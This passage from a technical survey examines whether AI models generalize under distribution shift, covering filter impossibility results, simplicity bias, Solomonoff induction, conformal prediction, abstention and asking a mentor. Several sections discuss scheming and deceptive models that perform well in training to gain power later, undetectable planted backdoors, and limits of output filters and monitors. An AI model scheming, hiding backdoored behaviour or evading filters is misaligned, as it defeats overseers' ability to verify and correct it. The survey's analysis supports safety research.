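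The impossibility theorems in the previous section show that unlabeled inputs from deployment don't remove the problem, even if the right answers never change. Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting the training data to match such inputs can be the right choice or a disastrous one. Suppose training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the right answer is yes except between 0.85 and 0.95. All deployment inputs lie above 0.95. The classifier must answer yes below some threshold and no above it. Ordinary training sets the threshold at 0.85, so the classifier wrongly answers no to every deployment input. Reweighting counts only the training examples above 0.95, where the answer is yes, and moves the threshold to 1, which makes every deployment answer correct.

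Reweighting cuts the error rate from 100% to nearly zero if the right answer in deployment is yes, but raises it from zero to nearly 100% if the right answer is no. The developer's data look the same in both cases. In the second case, the right answers change from training to deployment, but the general proof avoids this by using deployment inputs that never occur in training. Any classifier's error rates in the two cases then add up to 100%, as in Zhao's proof.

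Overlap between training and deployment inputs doesn't always solve the problem. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner) assumes that the right answers never change, that no input is more than twice as likely in deployment as in training, and that the learner knows a very simple class containing a perfect classifier for deployment. In the worst case, the required number of examples still grows with the number of possible inputs, $|X|$. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) shows that an error rate of 10% with 90% confidence then requires at least $\sqrt{0.6\,|X|}$ examples, labeled and unlabeled together. For 20-token texts with a vocabulary of 50,000, that is about $10^{47}$ examples.

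The difficulty arises because the known class may contain no good classifier for the training distribution. If it contains a perfect one, the learner can make the training risk arbitrarily small, and the deployment risk is at most twice the training risk. Assuming that nearby inputs usually have the same answer also helps, but not much when inputs have many dimensions. In Ben-David's guarantee for copying the answer of the nearest training example, halving the term that depends on sample size takes $2^{d+1}$ times as many examples in $d$ dimensions, or about $10^{30}$ times as many in 100 dimensions.

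### When a filter can be perfect

Low training loss does not fully determine a model's behavior, so a developer might check every output with a filter before releasing it. The filter can be any program that reads the prompt and the output and then passes or blocks the output, so it may itself be a language model. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) assumes that the model can produce every finite string, given a suitable prompt and random seed. Under this assumption, it proves that a filter that blocks all forbidden outputs and passes all permitted ones exists if and only if some algorithm can decide, for every string, whether it is forbidden.

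If an algorithm can correctly classify every string, it can serve as a perfect filter. Conversely, anyone with a perfect filter can classify a string by searching through prompts and seeds until the model produces it, then running the filter on that prompt and string. The search always ends because the model can produce every string. If no such algorithm exists, every filter misjudges infinitely many strings, because a finite list of corrections would repair a filter with finitely many errors.

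An algorithm can check for banned phrases, but no algorithm can determine for every program whether running it will delete a file. For any program, we can write a second one that simulates the first and then deletes a file. The second program deletes the file only if the simulation finishes, and no algorithm can determine that for every program, because doing so would solve the halting problem.

The theorem doesn't apply to a model with a maximum output length. Such a model has finitely many possible outputs, so a lookup table would be a perfect filter, although there may be no practical way to build it. The theorem also doesn't account for how often each string occurs. For any distribution of outputs, some filter never passes a forbidden output and blocks permitted ones as rarely as desired. It passes the permitted strings in a large enough finite set and blocks everything else, but no general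 procedure can construct it for every such set.

Amer and colleagues also show that monitoring actions can be easier than judging text. If a monitor sees every command a program issues and can block any of them, it can prevent all file deletions without predicting what the program will do.

### Possible failures and likely failures

Each of these proofs constructs a failure case: a model with nearly the same loss, a world with the same training data, or a string that a filter misclassifies. One such case is enough to refute the claim that every model with low loss behaves well in new situations, but we can't infer from it how often training produces a bad model or how often the world resembles the bad case. The proofs therefore rule out a guarantee based on the loss alone, but ordinary training may still usually generalize well.

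The number of bad predictors that fit a dataset doesn't determine how likely training is to pick one. In the experiment with a's and b's, ordinary training kept the rule far more often than random choice would have. In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers need a limit on how far they optimize general-purpose AI. One of their reasons is that far more predictors fit a finite dataset than are optimal on the true distribution, so models will continue to fail on some inputs even as models and datasets grow. They are right about the number of predictors, but they also accept that a model generalizes correctly when its inductive bias matches the structure of the world, so their prediction depends on how good that match is. The observed failures they cite are better evidence about the match than the number of predictors is.

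Existence proofs matter more when someone may have chosen the bad model on purpose. When Reizinger and colleagues pushed models away from the rule, the models broke it every time, with nearly the normal loss. Cryptographers have shown, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can alter its behavior on chosen inputs so that no feasible amount of testing reveals the change. A buyer who doesn't trust the supplier therefore can't rely on test results alone, even if the same behavior would be very unlikely to arise by accident.

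## Whether a preference for simple models fills the gap

Training favors simple models over others with equal loss, and simple rules often carry over to new cases. This is a good reason for optimism about new inputs, despite the existence proofs. For example, many formulas fit the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, but people who expect 10 next are usually right.

### How strong the preference is

Mathematicians have proved this preference only for simple kinds of model, such as linear ones. As Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) recount in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, gradient descent on a linear model with more weights than examples finds the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squared weights. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and its only training example has inputs $(1,1)$ and answer 2. The weights $(2,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(5,-3)$ all fit. Gradient descent starting from zero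 ends at $(1,1)$, so the model predicts 1 for the new input $(1,0)$. The other two sets of weights would predict 2 and 5.

For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied small networks that take seven bits as input and output yes or no. Each function is a complete table of outputs for the 128 possible inputs, so there are $2^{128}$ possible functions. They gave a network random weights 100 million times, recorded which function it computed each time, and estimated each function's complexity from how well its table compresses. The probability of a function fell roughly exponentially as its complexity rose.

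The number of functions also grows exponentially with complexity, so a weak preference for simple ones isn't enough. In networks with a narrow spread of initial weights, the preference roughly offset the larger number of complicated functions, so simple and complicated functions came up about equally often. When the spread was eight times as wide, the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times as likely as the average function, but most random networks computed complicated ones.

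Mingard and colleagues then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About $2\times10^{19}$ functions fit the training half perfectly, and a learner that picks one at random does no better than chance on the test half. When the target function was simple, networks with the strong preference made far fewer errors than those with the weak one. Both did poorly on complicated targets. This is good evidence that the preference causes generalization, because the researchers varied it while keeping the architecture fixed. But the test inputs came from the same small set as the training inputs, so the experiment doesn't show what happens under a distribution shift.

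### When the simple rule is a shortcut

A simple rule may hold only in the training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as a search for the shortest description of the data. With $N$ examples, a rule $p$ costs

$$L(p) + N\,D(p)$$

bits, where $L(p)$ is the length of the rule's own description and $D(p)$ is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. Imagine a classifier that learns to recognize water birds from photographs, with these hypothetical costs:

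| Rule | $L$ (bits) | $D$ (bits per example) | Cheapest when $N$ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water in the background | 100 | 0.11 | below 10,000 |
| The bird's anatomy | 1,100 | 0.01 | 10,000 to 500,000 |
| Anatomy plus clues to where the photo was taken | 6,100 | 0 | above 500,000 |

Only the anatomy rule works in a new place. Adding data therefore helps up to 10,000 examples, because a preference for simple models then stops favoring the shortcut, but adding data beyond 500,000 does harm. The preference leads the model away from the anatomy rule when the dataset is small and helps the model keep that rule when the dataset is medium-sized.

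Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, where a network had to decide whether the digit was below or above 5. The digit's color was an easy but unreliable clue, and small watermarks were an accurate clue that took many examples to learn. As the dataset grew, networks switched from color to shape in one version of the task and from shape to watermarks in the other. Across configurations, the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which networks switched had a correlation of 0.976. They estimated a rule's length from how quickly networks learned it in isolation, so "simple" here means "easy for this kind of network to learn". The theory could not have predicted the switches without those measurements, and the clues in real text are harder to separate.

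### The missing theorem

Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem linking an individual model's simplicity to its accuracy on new data. Classical learning theory concerns the class of models that training can choose from. A small class gets a good guarantee even if every model in it is complicated. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ look simple and have only one adjustable number, but they get no guarantee because their VC dimension is infinite.

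Which fit is simplest also depends on how we describe the same data. In the linear example above, suppose we measure $x_2$ in units a tenth as large, so that the training input becomes $(1,10)$. Gradient descent now ends at about $(0.02, 0.2)$ and predicts 0.02 for the input $(1,0)$, instead of 1.

Compression bounds seem to be a counterexample, since they are tighter when the particular model has a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that the bounds are tight only if models that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem. This slightly understates the bounds' value, because although the guarantee covers only the training distribution, a developer can check the description length after training.

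Someone who expects simple models to be right in new situations must therefore assume something about the world or the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues find it hard to believe that the world in general is simple. They also discuss the possibility that people collect and organize data in ways that create simple patterns. If so, those patterns may be missing from deployment inputs that nobody has organized.

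### A guarantee without the i.i.d. assumption

One theorem connects the simplicity of the process behind the data with prediction error, and it does not require i.i.d. data. It concerns a predictor that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, which resembles the idealized base model of Cohen and colleagues.

Suppose a process $\mu$ generates an endless sequence of symbols, and the probability of each symbol may depend on everything before it. The only assumption is that some program can compute these probabilities. Let $K(\mu)$ be the length in bits of the shortest such program in a fixed programming language. Solomonoff's predictor $M$ gives a text $x$ the probability

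$$M(x) = \sum_\nu 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x),$$

where the sum runs over all processes $\nu$ that programs can generate. To predict the next symbol, $M$ compares the probabilities of the text with each possible symbol added. Processes that predicted the earlier symbols badly have little influence on the result.

The theorem, as Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007) give it in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, is

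$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mu(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,M(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\big] \le K(\mu)\ln 2.$$

Each term on the left is the expected extra log loss at step $t$ from predicting with $M$ instead of $\mu$. The expectation is over the texts $x_{<t}$ that $\mu$ might have produced. The right side is the length of the program, converted from bits to nats.

The proof uses the fact that the sum defining $M$ includes $\mu$, so $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$ for every text $x$. The log ratio $\ln(\mu(x)/M(x))$ therefore never exceeds $K(\mu)\ln 2$, however long the text is. Taking the expectation and applying the chain rule for KL divergence gives the theorem.

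If the shortest program has 1,000 bits, the total extra loss over the infinite sequence is at most 693 nats. Over the first million symbols, the extra loss therefore averages less than 0.0007 nats per symbol. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls computability a very weak assumption. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, points out that it is still an assumption about nature and is hard to evaluate.

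The theorem covers some distribution shifts. A process that follows one rule for a million steps and then switches to another is computable, and its program contains both rules and the time of the switch. If encoding the new rule and the time of the switch takes 500 bits, the bound grows by at most 347 nats.

### When the errors fall

The bound limits the sum of the errors but not their timing. Chernov and colleagues note that $M$ is too general to allow useful statements about its accuracy at a particular step. For a predictable sequence, a bound of 693 nats would allow $M$ to give the correct next symbol a probability of 1% on 150 occasions. These errors could all come in a row, or when a mistake does the most damage.

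Chernov and colleagues also bound the total error that remains after $M$ has read a text $x$ of length $l$. Up to a constant, it is at most $(K(\mu\mid x) + K(l))\ln 2$, where $K(\mu\mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\mu$ that may use $x$ as input. Their example is a sequence that repeats one random color picture of 512 by 512 pixels. The original bound allows about 4.4 million nats of loss, because describing the picture takes 6.3 million bits. After the picture has appeared once, the new bound allows only a constant further loss.

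The improvement depends on what can be learned about the process from past data. In the switch example, the first million symbols may contain no information about the new rule. The bound on the remaining errors then still includes that rule's full length, and the errors are likely to come just after the switch, when a user would most want a guarantee.

### Why no real model inherits the bound

No program can compute $M$, and no computable predictor can replace it, because each one fails on some computable sequence. Sterkenburg gives a version of an argument for this by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor of yes-or-no symbols, we can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor, and the predictor loses at least 0.69 nats at every step. *Is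 there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* concludes that no elegant, constructive theory of prediction exists for computable sequences, even if computation and data are unlimited and the sequences are only moderately complex.

The bound also depends on the programming language. If a translator between two languages takes 10,000 bits, switching languages can add about 6,900 nats to the bound. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this leaves Solomonoff's approach either subjective or essentially uncomputable, because no computable approximation behaves like $M$ in the long run.

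Pretrained models nevertheless resemble $M$ in one respect, which is that their training favors a mixture. If each training text comes from a process chosen at random, the predictor with the lowest expected log loss is a mixture of those processes. It weights each process by its frequency in training, whereas $M$ uses powers of two set by program length. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study models that only approximate such a mixture, with a total KL divergence of $\eta$ bits over a text.

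If processes are as common as they were in training, the approximation adds on average at most $0.69\,\eta$ to the summed squared error of the predictions. For a single process with weight $w$, it can add on the order of $\eta/w$. In Solomonoff's mixture, this added error doubles with every extra bit of program length. Li and Teng prove that it can be this large by taking the mixture and replacing its predictions with coin flips after one rare beginning, which hardly affects the average loss.

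They also prove a bound for distribution shift. If no process is more than $C$ times as common in deployment as in training, the summed squared error exceeds that of the best predictor for deployment by at most

$$(\ln 2)\left(\sqrt{\log_2 C} + \sqrt{C\eta}\right)^2.$$

With $\eta = 0.01$, the formula gives about 9 for $C = 100$ and about 7,600 for $C = 1{,}000{,}000$. Each prediction contributes at most 2, so the total for a 1,000-token text can't exceed 2,000, and the larger figure is vacuous. Even $\eta = 0.01$ is optimistic, since small gaps at each token add up over a long text. Developers can lower $C$ for a rare kind of task by adding examples of it to the training data. If the task makes up 1% of the data, $C$ is at most 100 for a user who needs only that task.

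### Pretrained models as predictors of their source

If a pretrained model has learned the process behind its data, its answer to an unfamiliar prompt should be what that process would probably have produced. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) develop this view in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They compare training data to the output of a camera. The camera is everything that turns the state of the world into text in the dataset, including the people who write pages and the software that collects them. What they call a predictive model contains a model of the world and a model of the camera.

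The rival hypothesis is a deceptive model, which has some other long-term aim and predicts well in training only because this serves that aim. Since a deceptive model and one that aims only to predict would both fit the data, Hubinger and colleagues ask which is simpler. Both need a good model of the world, and given one, the goal of predicting the next token is very simple to specify. A different goal could therefore make a deceptive model only slightly simpler. They think the case for expecting deception is stronger when developers train a model to satisfy human preferences, because those are complicated to specify.

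The camera complicates this argument. A predictor needs a rule for extending the camera to cases the data leave open, such as a future in which nobody collects web pages. A deceptive model wouldn't need to store such a rule, because it could work out at the time which answer serves its aim, but it would need a way to recognize whether that aim had been achieved in any given state of the world. Hubinger and colleagues expect the outcome to depend on whether the predictor's rule or the deceptive model's test for its aim has the shorter description, and they suggest collecting data in as simple a way as possible to favor the predictor.

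They add that pretraining does little to encourage a model to represent its own situation and doesn't directly reward long-term planning. But predicting people requires some representation of how people plan, and later training could lead the model to use that representation in its own behavior. They consider it plausible but uncertain that a model remains a predictor after reinforcement learning. Their argument reasonably identifies what to compare, but nobody has measured the lengths it depends on.

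### The dispute over counting

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers a more pessimistic argument. A schemer is a model that performs well in training as a way to gain power later. Many long-term goals would make this a good strategy, while comparatively few make good performance an end in itself. A strict version of the argument treats all the goals as equally likely. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser version, in which schemers deserve serious attention because there are many ways to be one and no clear reason why training would avoid them. He estimates a roughly 25% chance that training an advanced, goal-directed model with standard methods would produce a schemer.

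In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) object that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalize, because functions that fit the training data but fail on test data vastly outnumber those that succeed on both. Yet trained networks often generalize. They also object that the result of a count depends on how one divides up the possibilities.

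Hubinger replied that the objection applies to counting functions but not to counting programs or weight settings. A simple function has many more implementations than a complicated one, so counting implementations correctly predicts that networks generalize. Measurements by Mingard and colleagues support both sides. Almost all of the $2\times10^{19}$ functions that fit their training data are useless, but random weights are far more likely to produce any given simple function than any given complicated one.

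The dispute then depends on whether schemers have more implementations than models without hidden aims, which no experiment has settled. Carlsmith's looser version of the argument doesn't need an exact count, so it gives more support for taking the possibility of scheming seriously than for any particular probability.

### Measuring simplicity inside the network

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue that two networks can perform equally well in training but differ in internal structure, so developers need to understand how data shape the algorithms inside a network. The paper's main theoretical tool is singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions.

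The theory measures a solution's complexity by its local learning coefficient, $\lambda$, which describes how precisely the weights must be set. For example, a model might have a single weight $w$ whose best value is 0. If the loss rises as $w^2$, cutting the permitted excess loss by a factor of 10,000 makes the range of acceptable values 100 times narrower, and $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the loss rises as $w^4$, the range becomes only 10 times narrower, and $\lambda$ is 1/4. A solution with a lower coefficient counts as simpler because its weights can be set less precisely.

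For Bayesian learning from $n$ examples, the theory gives each solution a cost of approximately

$$n\,\ell + \lambda\ln n,$$

where $\ell$ is its average training loss, and the solution with the lowest cost gets the most probability. Suppose a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 nats lower than a simple one and a coefficient 100 higher. The simple solution then wins until $n$ reaches about 117,000. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that a simple solution might follow the developers' specifications on most training inputs without capturing their intent. More data would eventually favor the intended solution, but training might stop too early.

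In one cited experiment, transformers learned to solve regression problems from examples in the prompt. During training, they first approached a general solution with a lower estimated coefficient and later settled on one that memorized the training tasks. The simpler solution was the one that generalized, and the order in which the two appeared fits the theory. However, the theory concerns Bayesian learning, and its application to gradient descent rests on experiments like this one.

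Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues discuss two objections to their program. The first is that testing and practical methods may be enough. They respond with a comparison to steam engines, which engineers built by trial and error until higher pressures caused fatal accidents and made a theory of heat necessary. The second is that networks may be too hard to understand. They reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large models, but concede that the understanding needed for safety may be out of reach.

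The coefficient also depends on the distribution that generated the training data, which limits its use in novel regimes. Weight changes that affect only inputs outside that distribution's support leave the training loss the same, and this can lower $\lambda$. A solution can therefore count as simple partly because the training data don't constrain its behavior on those inputs.

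## Methods that buy a guarantee by abstaining, asking or restricting use

A developer who can't show that a model will generalize correctly can still get a guarantee by limiting how the model answers or what it is used for. The model may give a range instead of a single value, decline some inputs, pass hard cases to a person or handle only one subject. These methods also rest on assumptions, but some don't assume that deployment inputs come from the training distribution.

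### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues pioneered in the 1990s, replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) describes a fast version that works with any trained model and needs only some examples with known answers that were not used in training.

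Suppose a model predicts delivery times, and on nine past deliveries its errors were 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 12 and 20 minutes. For the next delivery, the developer wants a range that contains the true time with 80% probability. That delivery will add a tenth error, and 80% of ten is eight, so the developer takes the eighth-smallest past error, 12 minutes, and predicts a range of 12 minutes either side of the model's estimate. The range misses only if the new error is one of the two largest of the ten, which happens 20% of the time if the new error is equally likely to have any rank.

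This equal chance follows from exchangeability, which means reordering the examples doesn't change their joint probability. Exchangeability is weaker than i.i.d. For example, cards dealt from a shuffled deck are exchangeable but not independent. With $n$ examples and a target of $1-\alpha$, the developer takes the error whose rank is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. The true coverage is then at least $1-\alpha$ and, if no errors are tied, at most $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

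The guarantee holds however bad the model is, but a bad model gives wide ranges. Too few examples also make the ranges useless. In the delivery example, a 95% target would require the tenth-smallest of nine errors, which doesn't exist, so the range would have to be infinite.

The promise is also only an average over inputs, so the misses might all fall on the unfamiliar ones.

### Correcting for a known shift

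Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, but Tibshirani and colleagues prove that weighting each past error by its density ratio restores the guarantee. Suppose the errors of 12 and 20 minutes came from rural deliveries and the other seven from city ones. The company then expands in the countryside, making the density ratio three times as high for rural deliveries as for city ones, so each rural delivery gets a weight of 3 and each city delivery a weight of 1. The new delivery also gets a weight, and its error is treated as infinite because it isn't known yet.

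If the new delivery is rural, the weights add up to 7 + 6 + 3 = 16. Errors of up to 12 minutes have 10/16 of the weight (63%), and errors of up to 20 minutes have 13/16 (81%). The range therefore grows from 12 to 20 minutes on either side. With a rural weight of 4 instead of 3, errors of up to 20 minutes would have only 79% of the weight, and no finite range would reach the target.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from airfoils, using 5,000 random splits of the data and a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal ranges covered 90.2% of test points without a shift and 82.2% with an artificial one. Weighting by the exact density ratio raised coverage under the shift to 90.8%, but coverage varied more from split to split because weighting reduces the effective number of examples. By a common rule of thumb, the nine deliveries with weights of 1 and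 3 count as about 6.8 equally weighted ones.

The correction has the same requirements as importance weighting, although *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) notes that a good approximation of the density ratio is enough. The standard method also assumes that the deployment distribution doesn't depend on the training data, as *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out. It therefore doesn't cover systems that use what they have learned to choose their next inputs, but later versions cover some of these.

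A developer who knows only that the shift is limited can skip the weights and accept a weaker guarantee. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) cites work showing that ordinary conformal prediction is robust to bounded shifts. Under the bound based on the largest density ratio, a 10% chance of missing the right answer can rise to at most 20% if no input becomes more than twice as likely.

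### Choosing a language model's outputs and prompts

A conformal set can contain several options for a multiple-choice question, but a set of possible texts is less useful. A hospital with machine-written radiology reports might prefer to know which reports it can trust. It could have doctors check some reports, train a second model on part of these to predict whether a report is acceptable, and use the rest to set a threshold for releasing new reports. A conformal argument can guarantee that, on average, at least 90% of the released reports are acceptable, whichever model wrote them. This guarantee requires the new reports to be exchangeable with the checked ones. If the second model predicts acceptability badly, the hospital can release few reports or none.

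Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, use related statistics to choose a prompt, the standing instructions that a developer adds to users' messages. In one example, an organization has 25 candidate prompts and wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of replies will have a toxicity score below 0.05. The method computes an upper bound for each prompt from a validation set of user queries and keeps the prompts that meet the requirement, if any do. With a simple correction for the number of candidates, a prompt would pass if 80 independent queries all produced replies below the toxicity limit. The organization can also bound the average toxicity of the worst replies, or how unequally toxicity is spread across users.

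The basic bounds require validation queries drawn i.i.d. from the deployment distribution. Zollo and colleagues extend some of these bounds to distribution shift, which again requires information about how the validation and deployment distributions are related. The method needs only a model's outputs, so it works with a commercial model whose weights are secret, as long as the supplier doesn't change the model without notice.

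### Declining unfamiliar inputs

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, guarantee few errors on deployment inputs from any distribution, even one that has nothing in common with the training distribution. Their classifier answers yes or no and may decline to answer. Declining isn't enough on its own, because an attacker can still repeat one bad input. The learner therefore also studies a batch of unlabeled deployment inputs before deciding which to decline. Its algorithm, Rejectron, has three steps:

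1. Train a classifier $h$ on the labeled training data.
2. Search the same class for another classifier that agrees with $h$ on nearly all training inputs but disagrees with it on many of the deployment inputs not yet declined.
3. Decline every input on which the two disagree, and repeat the search until it finds nothing.

The proof assumes that the class contains the true rule and that this rule stays the same in deployment. If $h$ still made many errors on the remaining deployment inputs, the true rule would agree with $h$ in training but disagree with it on many of those inputs, so the search would have found a suitable classifier and continued.

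Rejectron declines some training-like inputs and gets some deployment inputs wrong. With high probability, these two shares add up to at most about $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class and $n$ is the number of examples of each kind. For $d = 100$ and a million examples, the bound is about 1%, while the usual rate of $d/n$ without a shift gives 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can avoid the slower rate. If the best classifier in the class errs on 1% of inputs, no learner can guarantee a total much below 10%.

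Rejectron may decline a large share of deployment inputs. That share can exceed the share of training-like inputs it declines by as much as the total variation distance between the training and deployment distributions, so it may decline everything if the two don't overlap. In one experiment, a related algorithm was trained only on lowercase handwritten letters and tested on both lowercase letters and capitals. It declined mostly capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it classified. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using such methods where the declined inputs would come mainly from one group of people, as with face classifiers trained mostly on light-skinned faces.

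Rejectron runs in polynomial time if it has access to a routine that finds the classifier with the fewest errors on any labeled dataset, but for many classes of classifiers that task is intractable. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) gives provably efficient algorithms for a setting in which the learner may decline to return a classifier. The learner first compares training inputs with unlabeled deployment inputs. If they pass its test, it returns a classifier that is guaranteed to have a low error rate in deployment. The test must nearly always pass when the two input distributions are the same, so the learner can't refuse every time, but it may refuse after a harmless shift.

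The efficient algorithms cover simple classifiers, such as those with a flat decision boundary, and simple training distributions, such as a Gaussian. Web text is not known to follow any such distribution, and the VC dimension of large neural networks is far too high for Rejectron's bound to be useful.

### Regret bounds and irreversible mistakes

In online learning, a system makes predictions one at a time and finds out the right answer after each. Suppose one of a million candidate rules is always right. If the system follows the majority of the rules that have not yet been wrong, each mistake eliminates at least half of them, so it makes at most 19 mistakes, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. This bound is the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules, rounded down. For infinite classes of rules, the Littlestone dimension replaces the logarithm.

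More generally, a learner's regret is the difference between its total reward and that of the best fixed rule. Most theorems show that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps $T$, so the average regret per step goes to zero. The theorems hold even if past inputs are unrelated to future ones, but like Solomonoff's bound, they don't limit when the mistakes occur. A total of nineteen mistakes, which would be excellent for a spam filter, could include a fatal one for a self-driving car.

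Some definitions of regret also understate such mistakes, because they compare the learner with the best rule only in the situations the learner has reached. After a car has driven off a cliff, all actions are equally useless, so the learner's regret stops growing.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a choice between two untried actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner that can tell them apart only by trying one has to guess.

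### Asking a mentor

A learner that can ask a mentor what to do doesn't need to try dangerous actions. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) require the learner's total probability of causing a catastrophe, not just the average per step, to approach the mentor's as the number of steps $T$ grows. The share of steps on which the learner asks for help must also go to zero.

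They first prove that this is impossible in general, even if inputs are i.i.d. and similar inputs carry similar risks. For example, suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into 10,000 sections, and in each section one of two actions is safe. The other action carries an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000. Over a million steps, a learner that asks 1,000 times leaves at least 9,000 sections unexplored and guesses wrong in about half of them. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 80,000, although the mentor would never cause one.

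The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an ordinary online learner could learn. It relies on local generalization as well, meaning that copying the mentor's action from an earlier input at distance $r$ adds at most $Lr$ to the risk, for some constant $L$. The algorithm mostly follows a standard online learner, which sometimes asks the mentor at random. It also asks whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input for which the mentor chose the proposed action. The online learner makes few mistakes, and the distance rule limits how much risk each one adds.

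The number of questions grows as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ for inputs with $n$ dimensions. The 2025 paper lowers this to $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. Without the constants and other factors in the bounds, the share of steps on which the learner asks during a million steps would be:

| Dimensions | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

Reducing the 2025 figure for ten dimensions to 1% would take $10^{44}$ steps. The bound on the added risk of catastrophe falls just as slowly, so it is vacuous at a million steps in ten dimensions unless $L$ is very small. The theorems show that safe learning is possible in principle, but the bounds have little practical use for inputs as complex as language.

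A learner that avoids catastrophe may still do its job badly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether it could also earn nearly as much reward as the mentor when some actions are irreversible and it gets only one attempt. The 2025 paper proves that it can, even with infinitely many possible situations, while asking the mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero. Both papers' guarantees are relative to the mentor, so they are worthless if the mentor is reckless.

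### Asking when plausible models disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a learner that imitates a demonstrator without needing a distance between inputs. The learner maintains many possible models of the demonstrator and gives more weight to those that have predicted the demonstrator's actions well. At each step, it takes each action with the lowest probability that any model with substantial weight assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. Suppose one model gives "left" 70% and "right" 30%, while another gives each 50%. The learner then goes left with probability 50%, goes right with probability 30%, and asks with probability 20%.

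As long as the true model is among those considered, the learner never takes an action that the demonstrator would never take. If the learner asks the demonstrator with probability $\theta$, each action's total probability is at most $1+\theta$ times its probability under the demonstrator. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that $\theta$ tends to zero over time, and that events extremely unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the learner. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues later proposed replacing the base model in the KL penalty with this kind of cautious imitator.

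The bounds are extremely loose. Suppose there are two actions, the true model starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000, and the learner's settings keep that model under consideration with 99% probability. The learner could then ask the demonstrator for help half the time for about $4\times10^{20}$ steps without violating the theorem. Over 1,000 steps, the bound on unlikely events is informative only for events whose probability under the demonstrator is below about $e^{-360{,}000{,}000}$.

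The algorithm did far better in a simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. With about half a million possible models, it asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs. Only about 12,300 of those steps called for a recommendation, so it asked for help with about 4% of the recommendations.

The theorems assume that the learner's list of models includes the true one, as it did in the simulation. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this assumption is often unrealistic. If every model on the list makes the same mistake about a new situation, the learner won't ask for help.

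### Recognizing when to ask

The distance rule assumes that the learner can measure exactly how unfamiliar an input is. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes tests of this ability in CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the trained agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. The researchers then let agents hand over control to a mentor. Agents that used sophisticated novelty detectors to decide when to ask did no better than agents that asked at random at the start of a level.

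Two simple rules did best: asking when the agent's most probable action had a low probability, and asking with a fixed probability at every step. Asking at random works partly because an agent that misses the coin keeps playing and gets more chances to ask. It wouldn't help if pursuing the wrong goal did immediate harm.

Plaut also reports an experiment with 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks involving tools such as web browsers. Telling the models to quit in risky or unclear situations raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The result is encouraging but comes with no guarantee. Another language model did the scoring, and Plaut acknowledges that a general reminder about safety might have worked as well. Plaut accepts that an agent with bad aims would probably avoid asking, so the approach is meant for training agents, not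 for catching such an agent after deployment.

### Caution without a mentor

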